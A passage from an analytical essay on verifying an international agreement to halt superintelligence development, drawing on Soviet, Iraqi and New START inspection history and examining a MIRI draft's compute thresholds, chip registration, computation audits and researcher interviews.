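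Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk of inspections. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these problems would be embarrassing but would not weaken the country.

This supports Coe and Vaynman's theory, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds and wanted better relations with the West. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home can itself make agreements possible, because countries that expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Bad relations between the United States and China therefore don't rule out an agreement on AI.

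### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. Before 1991, the agency mainly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, most of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors had no routine right to search other places for undeclared work. Iraq secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

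American intelligence also failed to discover how large the programme was. Inspectors uncovered much of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. By then, Iraq had come very close to having a nuclear weapon. The IAEA later created the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

After the war, the UN sent inspectors with far greater powers, and the trade-off became severe. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would show the inspectors how to get past his guards. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated some of the inspection teams.

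Saddam obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Many American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections that did not threaten the regime. This conclusion is too strong, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once the UN lifted sanctions. Permanent inspections would have made restarting them much harder.

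### American and Russian limits after New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each country inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts that the pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020 and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. Both countries then had to rely mostly on their own intelligence for years before the treaty expired in February 2026. Satellites can count silos and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

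Days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Russia had also offered to keep the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The US government declined to hold talks under current conditions and wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported that the Russian government said it had received no reply.

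The declaration that China, Russia and the United States released in Shenzhen on 19 November contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The three governments also announced no timetable or format for their nuclear talks (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026).

Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. This may signal flexibility, but Trump said the same day that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for an end to China's build-up. China also has more to fear from inspections because its arsenal is much smaller, so an enemy that learned where the warheads were could hope to destroy a much larger share of them.

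### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the research institute MIRI have written a full draft of an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, but it would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

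Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits computation rather than capabilities. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an agreed list |
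| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

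The draft assumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Like the "red light" in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, this means inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended. Inspectors would still have to find the chips and check what they were running.

### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility, or to declare the facility where it already is. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments could use sales records, electricity data, satellites and informants to look for undeclared clusters.

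The table shows why small clusters are a problem. The power figures are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The times are based on each chip performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half an H100's maximum speed in a low-precision format.

| Cluster size in H100s | Power | How easily others could find it, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
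|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Intelligence services could probably find it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Below this size, it may be quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Likely to be difficult | 2 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore finish a banned run in less than two weeks, and Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone would find it. Under the American export rule of November 2026, a Chinese company can rent up to roughly 750 chips abroad without a licence, and even that many could finish a banned run in about 15 days.

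Governments can already find the largest data centres, many of which are public knowledge. Finding all the smaller ones would require help from each country's police and regulators, and a government that wanted to cheat could tell them not to look hard. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where it could check the declared material but missed the undeclared programme.

A complete register would also be a list of targets, because it would give the location, type and number of chips at every site. Scher and colleagues want to concentrate the chips partly so that other countries can disable them if someone breaks the agreement. The threat of losing the chips could deter cheating, but a country would have to trust its rival not to use the list for an attack.

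### Counting training runs

Once inspectors know how many chips a developer has, they can calculate the most computation it could perform. Sixteen H100s at the speed assumed above perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP, the level that requires approval, in about a week.

A large declared data centre could exceed the upper limit in an afternoon, so counting its chips would prove very little. Developers would have to report each run above 10²² FLOP before starting it and show officials the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could not take away any data or storage devices.

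Checking whether a company used a forbidden training method would reveal much more than the amount of computation. Training methods are among a company's most valuable secrets, and inspectors could remember them without taking any documents. The INF sensor could protect the design of permitted missiles because it only had to recognise one type. Inspectors of AI training would have to understand the code well enough to decide whether it used a forbidden method.

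The count could also miss a run that a developer split across several sites or disguised as many smaller runs. Today, outsiders can estimate the computation behind some models, but they can't confirm those estimates unless the developer cooperates. The arithmetic is simple enough to use now, if someone can verify the numbers.

### Confirming what a data centre computed

To check those numbers, inspectors must be able to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, since the draft would still allow existing models to run. They could do this by re-running some of the work the data centre recorded. If 1 percent of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

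However, 1 percent of a data centre with 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, enough to complete a banned run in 12 days. The inspectors would have to repeat their checks often. They would also need a way to know that the records were complete, because a sample cannot include work that nobody recorded.

Re-running the work could expose customers' private data or the parameters of a company's best model. The ideal solution would be a tamper-resistant device that examined everything but reported only whether the chips had broken the rules. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could do something similar. But after the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, a country might reasonably doubt that any inspector was neutral, and it would have the same doubts about a device its rival helped design.

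No such device is ready for use against a government determined to cheat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist skilled state attackers would take two to five years to develop, although less secure ones might be available within months. Until then, they think inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. They are trying to persuade governments to adopt the plan, so their judgement that this would work still needs independent testing.

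### Interviewing the people who do the research

Computing records cannot show whether a scientist has thought of a better training method. The draft would therefore ban some AI research and rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which might be few enough to track.

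Interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them now. But people can lie or refuse to talk, especially if their government threatens them, and a system that depends on lucky defections cannot offer much assurance. In Iraq, inspectors learned about most of the biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute.

Regular interviews would also give intelligence services a chance to recruit spies, and honest answers could reveal valuable ideas unrelated to superintelligence. For the researchers, a foreign official's questions about their work would be a serious intrusion.

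### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has major drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and a government could misuse its new powers to monitor computing and track researchers.

Scher and colleagues argue that going without the agreement is worse, because a superintelligence built in a race could cause human extinction or give a handful of people control of the most powerful technology ever made. Someone who thinks these outcomes very unlikely would not accept the agreement's drawbacks. Scher and colleagues also admit that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence.

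### What better algorithms do to the limits

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds every year. If this continued under the agreement, the limits would have to fall just as quickly to keep the same models out of reach.

| Years of progress | Upper limit needed to stop the same model | Equivalent of the 16-chip limit |
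|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 chips |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2 chips |

In less than three years, inspectors would have to monitor every H100 chip, and after that, ordinary computers too. A major discovery could shorten this period. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

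This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as computation. The restrictions would probably slow progress well below the historical rate, because developers achieved that rate while adding researchers and chips every year. But the agreement would let people keep using existing models, which can help with AI research, and a government could continue a small research programme in secret.

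Lowering the limits would also require rivals to agree. The head of the technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If a limit had become too loose, either country could therefore keep it in place by not approving the change.

### Whether superintelligence is easier to ban than other AI

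Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civil AI and separate from a country's wider economy. If so, it would have both properties that make a technology easier to inspect, and governments could ban it without inspecting every hospital and bank.

This would be plausible if a government built superintelligence in a separate programme like the Manhattan Project. Such a programme would probably need an enormous data centre, and inspectors could ignore most small civil systems. But the leading companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they sell. The chips, staff and training methods are largely the same, so inspectors might not be able to tell a dangerous model from a commercial one until the dangerous model was nearly finished.

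The draft agreement is good evidence of this difficulty. It is meant to stop only superintelligence, but it bans training runs smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1 and restricts research on how to train models. It needs a wide margin because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need.

The temptation to cheat would also be unusually strong if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a larger gain from cheating requires a higher chance of detection, and a total ban requires closer monitoring than a limit that allows some weapons. These effects could outweigh the advantage of having fewer sites to inspect.

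A ban on very large training runs would still be easier to check than most rules about how people use AI. To check the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, for example, inspectors would have to examine each country's command systems, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them. If the guardrails limit training, the governments will have to decide how much access to their data centres to give each other.
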